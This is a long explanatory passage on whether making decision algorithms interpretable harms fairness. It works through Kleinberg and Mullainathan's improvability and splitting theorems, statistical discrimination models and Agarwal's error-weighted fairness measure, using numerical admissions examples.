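# Does Requiring Interpretable Algorithms Make Them Less Fair?

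## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Colleges, lenders, employers and courts increasingly use algorithms to help them judge people. These algorithms take facts about a person and return a number, such as the predicted chance that the person will graduate or default on a loan, and the institution accepts or rejects people partly on that number. Many of these algorithms are too complicated for anyone to understand. Regulators and researchers have often asked for ones that people can understand, partly because they believe these will be fairer. Some economists and computer scientists think they will be less fair, because making an algorithm understandable usually means making it simpler, and simpler algorithms tend to be worse for people who are already disadvantaged.

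In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) use the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays to make ranking applicants simpler. They show that this causes two separate harms. First, applicants from poor schools who write excellent essays lose their chance to stand out. The second harm arises if fewer applicants from poor schools write strong essays because their schools had less to spend on teaching them. While the college reads essays, it can judge them directly and gains nothing by asking which group an applicant belongs to. Once it stops, group membership helps predict the quality of the unread essay. A college that cares only about picking the strongest class then has a reason to mark down everyone from the disadvantaged group, including the good writers. They prove general versions of both points for one formal definition of simplicity.

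### Features, labels and models

A feature is one recorded fact about a person that goes into a prediction, such as a test score, a postcode or the quality of an essay. The full list for one applicant is a feature vector, and in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's basic model every entry is a 0 or a 1. If a college drops the essay, it deletes one entry. Two applicants who differed only in that entry now look identical to the college, so both get the same score, which is the average for everyone who shares their remaining entries.

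The label is the outcome that a model learns to predict from past cases. For a college, it might be first-year grades, graduation, or earnings ten years later. Someone has to pick one, and each would produce a somewhat different ranking of applicants.

A proxy is a measured variable that stands in for something else, as medical spending can stand in for illness or a postcode for race. Features and labels can both be proxies, and the same proxy may be more accurate for one group than another. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) gives standardised tests as an example. Some families can pay for training and retakes, so the same score can predict different things about two applicants.

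A simple model is a prediction rule with few variables or steps, such as a short scorecard whose points a clerk could add up by hand, or a shallow decision tree, which sorts people with a handful of questions. A complex model has too many variables or interactions for a person to follow. Examples include neural networks and boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many small trees. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, describe how practitioners keep a model simple. They use fewer variables, choose a learning method whose output people can read, cap the number of branches in a tree, or add a penalty for complexity during training. Credit scorers often also require that a score move in only one direction as a given feature rises. These methods need not reduce accuracy. A penalty on complexity can make a model more accurate as well as easier to read,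 because it can stop the model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data.

A model is interpretable by design when a person can follow its structure. A post-hoc explanation is a simplified account of a complex model, produced after training. Some post-hoc methods build what Selbst and Barocas call a model of the model, such as a small decision tree that imitates a neural network. Others explain one decision at a time by varying a single feature, holding the others constant, and observing how the output changes. Selbst and Barocas warn that people readily take the reason for one decision as a general rule, when a complex model's output for a similar-looking case may depend on quite different factors.

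A college that keeps its complex model and adds a post-hoc explanation still uses the essays. The objection that simple rules discard information therefore does not apply to its decisions, though the explanation may be wrong.

### Measuring a disparity

A disparity is a measured difference between groups, and the choice of rate matters. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, describes three common standards. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, so the college should admit the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires that, among people who merit a yes, the same share of each group gets one. Equalised odds adds the matching requirement for people who merit a no.

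Suppose 100 applicants from rich schools and 100 from poor schools compete for 85 places. If admitted, 60 of the applicants from rich schools would graduate, as would 40 of those from poor schools. These numbers are invented to match the claim.

| Ranking | School | Future graduates admitted | Others admitted | Selection rate | Future graduates rejected | Others wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
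| With essay | Rich | 45 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 49% | 25% | 10% |
| With essay | Poor | 30 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 36% | 25% | 10% |
| Without essay | Rich | 51 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 59% | 15% | 20% |
| Without essay | Poor | 20 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 26% | 50% | 10% |

With essays, the college makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, so it meets equal opportunity and equalised odds, but it still fails statistical parity by 13 percentage points. If *p* is the share of a group who would graduate, *t* is the share of those people whom the college admits, and *f* is the share of everyone else in the group whom it admits, then the group's selection rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap in selection rates is the difference in *p* multiplied by (*t* − *f*), which is 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.13. The gap closes only if both groups have the same *p*, or if *t* equals *f*, in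 which case admission is unrelated to whether an applicant would graduate. A study can therefore find a rule fair on error rates and unfair on selection rates without contradiction.

Without essays, every gap widens. The difference in selection rates grows to 33 percentage points, and the college rejects half of the future graduates from poor schools, compared with 15% of those from rich ones. It also admits 71 future graduates instead of 75. A real college could not fill in this table, because it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. Researchers who study real decisions have to estimate those outcomes or do without them.

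### The usual presumption and an early objection

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a careful version of the belief that interpretability serves fairness. They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, and argue that people need it because some aims cannot be completely specified. Nobody can list in advance every confounding factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. Engineers can quantify ordinary uncertainty, such as the error in a missile's estimated position, but not a bias that no one has thought of. Their example is word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The developers did not intend to build in gender bias, and people noticed it only afterwards. If a system can explain its reasoning, people at least have a chance of noticing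 such biases.

Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that interpretability "can assist" in checking whether a system is fair. They note that fairness researchers had already expressed their criteria mathematically and made good progress without needing interpretability.

Much of the later literature was less precise. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also discuss fairness. Kleinberg and Mullainathan read the European Union's data protection law as resting on a similar premise. Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles on explanation and fairness and identified seven recurring claims, from the idea that explanations let people report unfairness to the idea that they make a system feel fairer. Many of the articles did not specify which kind of explanation would help or which kind of fairness it would serve. Deck and colleagues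 also cite researchers who hold that a fairness audit needs no explanations.

David Weinberger, a senior researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, attacked the presumption with a different argument in a January 2018 Wired op-ed, *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency*, and in a longer version on Medium. In a passage that Quartz quoted, he wrote that people build models by "reducing the variables to a set small enough for our intellects to understand". Machine learning can produce models that work but that nobody can reduce to that size, so insisting on understanding them means discarding part of what makes them useful. Weinberger proposed that society argue instead about what a system should optimise, such as whether a self-driving car should favour speed or safety. Regulators could settle such questions without knowing how the car's neural network works. Quartz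 reasonably added that people sometimes need to know the cause of a particular failure, as when NASA loses a satellite.

Weinberger's complaint, as Quartz reports it, was mostly about lost accuracy and nuance. Someone could agree with him and still think the loss is worthwhile for the sake of fairness. Kleinberg and Mullainathan dispute that trade-off, because in their model simplification reduces both accuracy and fairness. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, instead argues for models that are interpretable by design, because post-hoc explanations do not faithfully describe the models they explain. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also holds that post-hoc methods cannot reliably certify a model as fair when the examiner sees only its inputs and outputs, and it treats misleading explanations as a built-in risk of these methods. The two sides are partly discussing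 different things, since a simple rule might treat a group worse and also make that treatment easier to notice.

### Three routes for human bias

A stronger form of the claim is that requiring interpretability lets human prejudice into the algorithm. This could happen in at least three ways, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

Coarse categories can work like stereotypes even when nobody bears any ill will. *A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making* (Fryer and Jackson, 2008) shows how, using a model of human memory. In its example, an employer has met 100 workers, 90 white and 10 black, and half of each group are highly skilled. The employer can remember only three categories, so two of the four types of worker must share one. Fryer and Jackson assume that the employer makes each category as uniform as possible, which means minimizing the workers' total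 distance from the average of their category. Merging the two white types gives a total of 45. Merging the low-skilled workers of both races gives 9, as does merging the high-skilled. Merging the two black types gives only 5, because there are so few black workers. The employer therefore separates skilled from unskilled white workers but puts all black workers in one category, and so underrates every skilled black worker.

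Kleinberg and Mullainathan explicitly link this to algorithms, arguing that a model that must group distinguishable people together is in effect building stereotypes from data. Fryer and Jackson are more cautious about how far the pattern extends, because in their model a group can receive less accurate predictions as a result of growing in number. The evidence on this route includes mathematical proofs and experiments that train simple and complex models on the same data. *Break Out of a Pigeonhole* (2023) compared five recommendation algorithms and found that the simpler ones tended to introduce more stereotypes, though the more complex ones were worse at matching the mix of categories that users prefer. Recommending items is quite different from granting loans, so this result is suggestive at best.

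Bias can also enter when people choose a scorecard's few variables, the points each is worth and the label. Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argue that such choices are never neutral, because any fixed list of features describes some people better than others. Their examples include an 89-year-old who is an active gymnast, whom a standard list may describe poorly. Designers who keep only the features that many people share will often cut the ones that matter most to small minorities. Removing information can also make labels noisier. Elstner and Potthast cite a study in which this happened after researchers tried to reduce bias by withholding patients' backgrounds from experts labelling x-rays.

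But this can also happen with complex models, which have a fixed, if longer, list of features and a label that somebody chose. An algorithm can also select the variables for a short scorecard with little human input. Comparing two models trained on the same biased label won't reveal the bias in that label, because it affects both models. The useful evidence here comes from scores in real use, and from cases where someone changed a variable or a label and researchers could see who gained and who lost.

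Bias can also enter after a model is built, when people who can read it approve, alter or override it to fit what they already believe. Selbst and Barocas describe a well-known case in which reading a model helped. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model of pneumonia risk had linked asthma to a lower chance of death. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because asthma patients came to hospital sooner and got faster, more intensive care. Anyone with a little medical knowledge could see that asthma itself was not protective. Selbst and Barocas then ask what would have happened if the link had been with skin cancer. Doctors would have had no ready explanation for that link, which might have been an accident of the data or a real discovery.

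Selbst and Barocas worry that people reject valid patterns that look strange and accept false ones that sound right. While writing about a famous model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs, they disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow, and realised that the story would have convinced them either way. Anecdotes like this don't show how often intuition is wrong, or whether its errors fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. Measuring this requires experiments in which some people see how a model works and others do not, along with records of when officials overrule a score and for whom.

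## The mathematical case against simple rules

Kleinberg and Mullainathan study a college that puts applicants who differ into the same category and gives them all one score. Nobody in their model is prejudiced, and the college knows the average quality of every category exactly. They prove that some other rule would always improve both the quality of the people admitted and the share who are disadvantaged. They also prove that whenever a college that ignores group membership simplifies its ranking, it creates an incentive to mark down everyone in the disadvantaged group, as in the essay example.

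### The model

Each applicant has a list of features, written *x*, and each feature is 0 or 1. Each applicant belongs to an advantaged group, A, or a disadvantaged group, D. An applicant's true quality, *f*(*x*), is whatever the college wants more of. Quality depends only on the features, so two applicants with the same features are equally good regardless of group. Every combination of features occurs in both groups, and no two sets of applicants have the same average quality by coincidence.

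The groups differ in how often their members have the features that make for high quality. Let *μ*(*x*, A) be the share of all applicants who belong to A and have features *x*, and define *μ*(*x*, D) in the same way. The disadvantage condition is that whenever *f*(*x*) > *f*(*x*′),

*μ*(*x*, A) / *μ*(*x*, D) > *μ*(*x*′, A) / *μ*(*x*′, D).

In other words, the ratio of A applicants to D applicants rises with every step up in quality. This condition is stronger than D having a lower average quality. It is consistent with D's schools giving their pupils fewer chances to build a strong application, while a strong application is worth the same from anyone.

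In the model, the college sorts applicants into cells instead of ranking each person by *f*, and scores each cell by its members' average quality. It admits whole cells from the highest score down, and draws at random from the last one if there isn't room for everyone in it. The score has to be the true average, so the college can't adjust it to help or hurt anyone.

A rule counts as simple if every cell fixes the values of some variables and ignores the rest, and at least one cell mixes applicants of different quality. Without the second condition, the college would not have simplified anything. Group membership can be one of the variables. A college produces cells like this if it looks at only three features out of twenty, or if it uses a decision tree, where each endpoint holds everyone who gave the same answers on the way to it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results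 extend to weighted sums of features, which many scorecards use.

They judge a rule by two numbers, both of which depend on the admission rate *r*, the share of applicants the college admits. Efficiency, *V*(*r*), is the average quality of the people admitted. Equity, *W*(*r*), is the share of them who belong to D. If *v*(*t*) is the score of the applicant at position *t* in the ranking, and *w*(*t*) is the share of D applicants in that person's cell, then

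*V*(*r*) = (1/*r*) ∫₀ʳ *v*(*t*) d*t* and *W*(*r*) = (1/*r*) ∫₀ʳ *w*(*t*) d*t*.

One rule strictly improves on another if quality and D's share are both at least as high at every admission rate, and both are higher at some particular rate. This standard is demanding because a college must have no reason to object to the new rule, whether it cares only about quality or only about D's share, and however many places it has to fill.

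### A worked example

Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate the model with two features and two groups of equal size. Suppose that A applicants have the first feature with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8, independently, while for D applicants the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. An applicant with both features has a quality of 1. Everyone else has a quality close to 0, though having only the first feature is very slightly better than having only the second, which is very slightly better than having neither. Those small differences prevent ties, and the figures here round them to zero. Out of 10,000 applicants, the numbers are:

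| First feature | Second feature | Quality | From A | From D | A applicants per D applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 3,600 | 100 | 36 |
| Yes | No | about 0 | 900 | 400 | 2.25 |
| No | Yes | about 0 | 400 | 900 | 0.44 |
| No | No | 0 | 100 | 3,600 | 0.03 |

The last column rises with quality, so the disadvantage condition holds.

Now suppose the college looks only at the first feature, which exactly half of the applicants have. Of those 5,000, 3,700 are strong, so their average quality is 0.74, and 500 (10%) come from D. At any admission rate up to 50%, the college draws at random from this pool, so it gets the same averages.

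The college can do better by ranking the 100 strong D applicants first and leaving the rest of the order unchanged. With 1,000 places, it admits those 100 and draws the other 900 at random from the remaining 4,900 people who have the first feature. About 661 of the 900 will be strong, and about 73 will come from D. Average quality rises to 0.76 and D's share to 17%. The new rule is no worse at any admission rate, though its advantage shrinks as the college adds places, and at 5,000 places the two rules admit the same people.

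If the college used both features in full, it would fill its 3,700 places with exactly the 3,700 strong applicants, for the highest possible average quality of 1. But only 100 of them come from D, which is less than 3%, compared with 10% under the one-feature rule. Both features count against D, so a college that looks at only one of them admits more D applicants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan concede that this seems to support the intuition that simpler rules are fairer, but they call the intuition misleading because another rule beats the simple one on both quality and D's share of places. Unlike the complete model, that rule works by ranking strong D applicants above equally strong A applicants.

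Knowing applicants' groups can also hurt D. Suppose the college still looks only at the first feature but now learns each applicant's group. Among people with the first feature, 3,600 of the 4,500 from A are strong, compared with 100 of the 500 from D. Their averages are 0.80 and 0.20, so a college that wants quality puts the A applicants first. With 4,500 places, it admits all of them and nobody from D. Average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.80, but the college rejects 100 strong D applicants while admitting 900 weak A applicants. If it had looked at the second feature, it would have known who was strong, and learning applicants' groups would not have improved its choices.

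This table gives average quality, followed by D's share of those admitted, for each of these rules.

| Rule | 10% admitted | 37% admitted | 45% admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.74, 10% | 0.74, 10% | 0.74, 10% |
| First feature only, but strong D applicants go first | 0.76, 17% | 0.74, 11% | 0.74, 10% |
| First feature, split by group | 0.80, 0% | 0.80, 0% | 0.80, 0% |
| Both features, D applicants first when tied | 1.00, 10% | 1.00, 3% | 0.82, 11% |
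| Both features, group ignored | 1.00, 3% | 1.00, 3% | 0.82, 8% |

### Every simple rule is improvable

The improvability theorem generalises the step of moving strong D applicants to the front. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule is strictly improvable, for any number of features and any pattern of quality that meets their conditions.

The easiest case is a pure lottery, which puts everyone in a single cell. In the example, a lottery admits people with an average quality of 0.37, half of them from D, whatever the admission rate. If the college instead admits the 100 strong D applicants first and then runs the lottery, at a 10% admission rate the average quality rises to 0.43 and D's share to 55%. The general proof uses the same idea, identifying some applicants who are in the wrong place and moving a small fraction of them.

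The slice has to be thin because removing strong applicants from a cell lowers the average of those who stay, and removing too many could drop the cell below others in the ranking. A small enough slice leaves the order intact. In practice, this means holding a lottery among applicants who are identical on paper, moving a few up and leaving the rest where they are. For a class of rules slightly wider than the simple ones, Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a rule that can be strictly improved only by splitting identical applicants in this way.

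Choosing the slice is easy when a cell mixes qualities and contains both groups. Such a cell fixes certain features and ignores the group, so it contains the same combinations of features for A and D. Its best combination includes some D applicants, who are better than the cell's average. Moving a slice of them up replaces weaker people, some from A, with stronger people who are all from D, so both measures rise. The college could instead move a slice of the cell's worst A applicants down, with the same effect. Neither move relies on the disadvantage condition.

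The hard case is a rule whose mixed cells each contain only one group. Promoting the best people in an all-D cell raises quality, but it may only reshuffle D applicants among themselves and leave D's share where it was. To raise both measures, the college needs to find a combination of features for which it scores the A applicants higher than the D applicants, although the two are equally good. What it should do next depends on their true quality:

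- If their quality is at least as high as the A score, it is underrating the D applicants, and it moves a slice of them up past the A cell.
- If their quality is no higher than the D score, it is overrating the A applicants, and it moves a slice of them down past the D cell.
- If their quality lies in between, it takes equal slices of both and puts them together in a new cell in the middle.

The college that split its one-feature rule by group scores applicants with both features at 0.80 if they come from A and 0.20 if they come from D, although their true quality is 1. At a 45% admission rate, moving the 100 strong D applicants to the front of the ranking raises the average quality of the admitted class from 0.800 to 0.804 and D's share of it from zero to 2.2%.

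It remains to show that the college can always find such a combination, and here the disadvantage condition does its work. One consequence of the condition is that in any set of two or more combinations of features, the A applicants have a higher average quality than the D applicants. Now imagine scoring the D applicants twice, once with the cells that the college really uses for D and once with the cells it uses for A. Across the whole of D, both sets of scores average out to the same number, which is D's mean quality. The real scores therefore can't all be higher than the imagined ones. For at least one combination, the real D score is no higher than the score those applicants would get under A's cells. But under A's cells the A applicants score higher still, by the consequence just mentioned. So for that combination the college scores A above D. (Cells with only one combination need slightly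 different handling, because there the two averages are equal.)

Kleinberg and Mullainathan show with a counterexample that a lower average for D would not guarantee this step. But they can relax other parts of the set-up. Features can take any finite number of values, and a cell can contain different combinations for the two groups, as long as one group's combinations include all of the other's. They call these broader rules "graded".

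### Why simplifying makes group membership useful

The splitting theorem applies to any group-blind rule that puts applicants of different quality in the same cell, whether or not the rule is simple. If the college splits every cell by group, efficiency rises at some admission rates and falls at none, while equity sometimes falls and never rises.

In their proof, Kleinberg and Mullainathan split group-blind cells one at a time. Each of these cells holds the same combinations of features for both groups, so by the disadvantage condition its A members have a higher average quality than its D members. Splitting the cell moves the A members up the ranking and the D members down. Each measure moves in the same direction with every split, so the effects add up.

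A college that ranked people by their true quality would gain nothing from this, because both halves of every cell would have the same score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a real-world parallel to the theorem in research that found racial gaps in callbacks grew after employers lost access to applicants' criminal records.

Knowing an applicant's group helps D in the improvability theorem and hurts D in the splitting theorem because the college uses the knowledge differently. To improve a simple rule on both measures, the college has to look at features the rule ignores and use them to identify particular D applicants whom the rule underrates, or A applicants whom it overrates. A college that learns only the group can only mark whole categories up or down. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend letting their rules use group membership partly on the ground that colleges already openly consider many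 forms of disadvantage, such as growing up in a poor area.

### When group membership displaces a relevant feature

So far the college has added group membership to what it already knows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also consider a college limited to a fixed number of variables, as a rule-maker might require for readability. Using group membership then means leaving out a feature that actually affects quality, and they show that group membership can still be chosen over such a feature.

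In their construction there are three features, and an applicant has a quality of 1 if at least two of them are present and 0 otherwise. A applicants have each feature with probability 1 − *ε*, and D applicants have each with probability *ε*, where *ε* is small. The college may look at one variable only. If it picks a feature and admits everyone who has it, it takes in half of all applicants, and their average quality is

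(1 − *ε*)(1 − *ε*²) + *ε*(1 − (1 − *ε*)²).

The first term covers the A applicants and the second covers the D applicants. If it picks group membership and admits all of A, the average is

(1 − *ε*)³ + 3*ε*(1 − *ε*)².

With *ε* = 0.1, the feature gives 0.910 and the group gives 0.972. (The sums printed in the paper are twice as large because they omit a factor of one half for the size of each group, but this doesn't change the comparison.) Group membership does better because it carries some information about all three features, while within a group, knowing one feature helps little in predicting the other two. The group's value minus the feature's is *ε*(1 − 4*ε* + 2*ε*²), which is positive as long as *ε* is below about 0.29.

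Judging by group gives D none of the places, whereas judging by one feature would have given it 10%. Kleinberg and Mullainathan offer this only as proof that such cases exist, and they don't know how common the conditions for it are. But the construction suggests a risk in asking an algorithm for the most accurate rule with three or four variables. If the candidate variables include group membership or a close proxy for it, a tight limit on the number of variables may make the algorithm more likely to choose that variable.

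### The link to stereotypes

Kleinberg and Mullainathan chose their definition of a simple rule partly because it resembles the way people form categories. The category "red cars", for example, specifies an object's color and type but not its age or make. Psychologists find that people handle such categories more easily than ones like "things that are red or are cars", which the definition excludes. If stereotyping means treating people the same when one could tell them apart, the improvability theorem applies to human stereotypes as much as to algorithms.

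"Simplicity Creates Inequity" concludes that when one group is disadvantaged, every way of stereotyping increases inequity, which is stronger than what it proves. Its theorem shows only that some other rule would be both more efficient and more equitable. Lumping people together can still raise D's share compared with judging everyone on full information. In the worked example, with 3,700 places, the college that ignores the second feature admits more than three times as many D applicants as the college that uses both. But 26 strong D applicants miss out on a place that full information would have given them.

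Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model works differently from Fryer and Jackson's model of an employer with three memory categories. In Fryer and Jackson's model, both races are equally skilled, and the employer lumps black workers together because there are few of them. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, the groups can be the same size, and the problem comes from their unequal features. The models also differ in why people notice group membership. Fryer and Jackson suppose that people keep track of race because it matters in their social lives, and that the habit carries over into hiring. In their example, the employer does better to sort workers mainly by skill only if predicting skill is worth at least 1.8 times as much to her as predicting race. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, nobody cares about group membership for its own sake, and a college uses it only to guess at information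 it has chosen to ignore.

Both kinds of stereotype are also accurate on average, which is not how most people use the word. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) describes separate research by Bordalo and colleagues in which people judge a group by the traits that seem most representative of it. Beliefs formed that way can be false, and giving people correct averages might help. It would not help in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, because the college already has them.

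### The link to statistical discrimination

Economists had studied something close to the splitting theorem since the 1970s. They call it statistical discrimination, which Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, define as using visible characteristics as a proxy for relevant ones that the decision-maker can't observe. In Edmund Phelps's original model, an employer sees a test score *θ*, which equals a worker's true skill plus random noise. If skill has variance *σ*² within a group, the noise has variance *σ*ₑ², and the group's average skill is *μ*, the employer's best estimate of the worker's skill is

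*wθ* + (1 − *w*)*μ*, where *w* = *σ*² / (*σ*² + *σ*ₑ²).

The employer puts more weight on the group average when the test is noisier. Suppose two workers both score 70, and their groups average 60 and 50. With *w* = 0.5, the employer rates them at 65 and 60. With a better test, for which *w* = 0.9, the ratings are 69 and 68, and with a perfect test both are 70. A college that drops features is in effect choosing a noisier test, and the splitting theorem describes the same shift from judging the person towards judging the group.

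Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out two differences between their results and the older models. First, the employer in the older models can't observe some information, while their results also cover a decision-maker who has the information and chooses not to use it. Second, the improvability theorem applies even to simple rules that never look at group membership, so the harm does not depend on anyone using the group as a proxy.

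Phelps also considered groups with the same average skill but tests of different quality. The employer then gives less weight to scores from the noisier test. This hurts high scorers in that group and helps low scorers, but if the employer pays everyone their estimated skill, both groups earn the same average wage. When people compete for a limited number of places, the groups no longer fare equally. Fang and Moro describe a model by Cornell and Welch in which candidates far outnumber jobs, so only people with the very highest estimates get hired. Hardly anyone from the group with the noisier test can reach an estimate that high, and as competition increases, the chance that the other group takes every job approaches one. Selective colleges are in much the same situation, so a simplification that removes the best evidence about one group could exclude it even if the groups are equally able.

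Removing evidence can also help such a group. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) models a college that stops using one of its measures of applicants' skill. The groups have the same average skill, but the measures are more precise for some groups than for others. Dropping the measure raises diversity only if a particular condition holds. In every group, though, applicants above a certain skill level become less likely to get in. This matches Kleinberg and Mullainathan's account of who gets hurt, but it doesn't settle whether the group's share of places rises or falls.

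These models take people's skills as given, but Fang and Moro also cover models in which workers decide how much to invest in their skills, knowing how employers will judge them. In one by Lundberg and Startz, the amount a worker invests is proportional to the weight *w* that employers put on the test. A group whose test has *w* = 0.5 invests half as much as it would if the test were perfect, and earns less on average despite starting with the same ability. In Kenneth Arrow's version, the groups can start out identical. Employers expect one group to invest less, so its members see less point in investing, and the expectation comes true. If applicants respond to a simplified rule in the same way, they will put less effort into whatever the college has stopped looking at, and the rule could create some of the disadvantage that Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume.

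### Measuring fairness by errors

Equity is a crude measure. A college could maximise it by admitting nobody from A, and a college that never made a mistake could still score badly. Agarwal (2021), in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, keeps most of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's framework but counts errors instead. Each applicant is either good or bad, and a cell's score is the probability that someone in it is good. Unfairness is a weighted sum of four kinds of error:

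*α* × (good D applicants rejected) + *β* × (bad A applicants admitted) + *γ* × (good A applicants rejected) + *δ* × (bad D applicants admitted).

Agarwal requires that *γ* ≤ *α* and *δ* ≤ *β*, so a mistake that hurts D never counts for less than the same kind of mistake that hurts A. Many fairness measures, by contrast, depend only on the size of the gap between two groups' error rates, so a gap that hurts D counts the same as one that hurts A. An earlier version of Agarwal's measure, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness, Interpretability, and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020), left out the last two kinds of error.

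The main theorem is that for any group-blind simplification that mixes applicants with different scores, some other rule is strictly better on both accuracy and this measure of fairness. That rule is also strictly better on equity. The proof again moves a small number of the best D applicants in a mixed cell up the ranking. In the worked example, with 10,000 applicants and 1,000 places, the expected errors change as follows.

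| Error | First feature only | Strong D applicants first |
|---|---|---|
| Good D applicants rejected | 80 | 0 |
| Bad A applicants admitted | 180 | 165 |
| Good A applicants rejected | 2,880 | 2,939 |
| Bad D applicants admitted | 80 | 73 |

Only the third kind of error becomes more common, rising by 59. The first kind falls by 80 and carries at least as much weight, so unfairness falls for any weights Agarwal allows, unless they are all zero. The general argument is similar, because good A applicants lose places only to D applicants who are more likely to be good than the people they replace.

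How much the theorem adds depends on the weights. If all four are equal, unfairness is the total number of errors, and the theorem reduces to the undisputed claim that a more detailed rule can be more accurate. If *γ* and *δ* are zero, only errors that hurt D count. How fair the complete model is also depends on the measure. With 3,700 places, a college that uses both features makes no errors, so it is perfectly fair by Agarwal's measure, although under 3% of those it admits come from D. By Kleinberg and Mullainathan's measure of equity, it does worse than a college that uses only the first feature.

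Agarwal presents the theorem as an advance partly because it does not need the disadvantage condition, which is hard to satisfy because it has to hold for every pair of feature combinations. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own proof already covers group-blind rules without the condition, since they need it only for rules whose mixed cells each contain a single group. Agarwal goes further for graded rules, proving that without the condition some other rule is still strictly better on accuracy and fairness and no worse on equity. Guaranteeing a strict gain in equity as well requires the condition. So does the splitting theorem, which has no counterpart in Agarwal. Without the condition, the D half of a cell might have the higher average, and a college that cared only about quality would then have a reason to favour D.

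## What the mathematical case assumes and leaves out

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple rule there is a better one. They don't prove that the most accurate complex model is better, and in their own two-feature example it isn't. Their proof also relies on assumptions that real institutions rarely meet. Some computer scientists think well-made simple models usually lose very little.

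### Which rule is better

Suppose again that the college has 3,700 places for 10,000 applicants. Exactly 3,700 applicants are strong, and 100 of those come from D.

| Rule | Average quality | D applicants admitted | Strong D applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.740 | 370 (10.0%) | 74 |
| First feature, but strong D applicants go first | 0.742 | 394 (10.6%) | 100 |
| First feature, but weak A applicants who have it go behind everyone else who has it | 0.902 | 451 (12.2%) | 90 |
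| True quality | 1.000 | 100 (2.7%) | 100 |

Ranking by true quality lowers D's share, so it does not strictly improve on the one-feature rule. A college choosing between the two has to decide how much quality it would give up for a larger share of D applicants. It might also care that 296 of the 370 D applicants it admits under the one-feature rule are weak.

The two rules in the middle of the table strictly improve on the one-feature rule. Moving strong D applicants to the front makes little difference at this admission rate, while moving weak A applicants back raises quality by more than a fifth. Both rules treat people with the same features differently depending on their group.

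In this example, the college can't get a strict improvement any other way. With 5,000 places, the one-feature rule already admits the best half of the applicants, so a strictly better rule has to admit the same 5,000 people. With fewer places, the college can only change the mix of people who have both features and people who have just the first. If the college ignores group, admitting more people with both features raises quality but lowers D's share, and admitting fewer does the opposite.

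An institution that can't use group membership can't adopt either of the better rules in the table. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that these rules use group membership mainly to repair the harm that simplification does to D. They add, reasonably, that even where the law forbids using a characteristic, lawmakers need to know the ban's downsides.

The theorem also applies to complex models. A group-blind model with a thousand variables is strictly improvable if its scores are true averages and people of different quality share at least one score. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect such a model to be fairer than a decision tree with five variables.

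### A lower average is not enough

The disadvantage condition requires the ratio of A applicants to D applicants to rise with every step up in quality. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show what can go wrong if D is merely worse on average. Their counterexample has these numbers for every 100 applicants:

| First feature | Second feature | Quality | From A | From D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 | 4 | 6 |
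| Yes | No | 0.60 | 6 | 2 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | 6 | 7 |
| No | No | 0.02 | 34 | 35 |

A's average quality is 0.1816 overall and D's is 0.174, but D applicants have the higher average both among people with the first feature (0.825 against 0.72 for A) and among people without it (0.05 against 0.047). If the college looks at the first feature and group, it can raise D's share further only by lowering the quality of its class, so this simple rule is not strictly improvable. The splitting theorem fails too, because a college that started with the first feature alone would raise both quality and D's share by learning applicants' groups.

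This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison between two groups reverses once people are sorted by a third variable. A is ahead overall because more of its members have the first feature, which matters most, while D's members more often have the second. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that it's debatable whether D is disadvantaged, since it supplies six of the ten best applicants. They also don't know how far they could weaken their condition. With 20 yes-or-no features, the condition would require the ratio to rise across more than a million combinations. Simple rules that ignore group are strictly improvable even without the condition.

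### Perfect information

The college in the model knows exactly how good every kind of applicant is. A real college has to estimate this from past students, and its estimates will be poor for rare kinds. Strong D applicants are 1% of the pool in the two-feature example, so a sample of 500 past cases would contain about five of them.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, work out how a shortage of data changes the cost of simplicity. They treat a demand for interpretability as a constraint on learning. Out of all the models a method could choose, someone marks a subset as interpretable, and the method has to choose from that subset. The error of the model it chooses has two parts:

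error = (lowest error of any model in the set) + (extra error from picking the wrong model on limited data).

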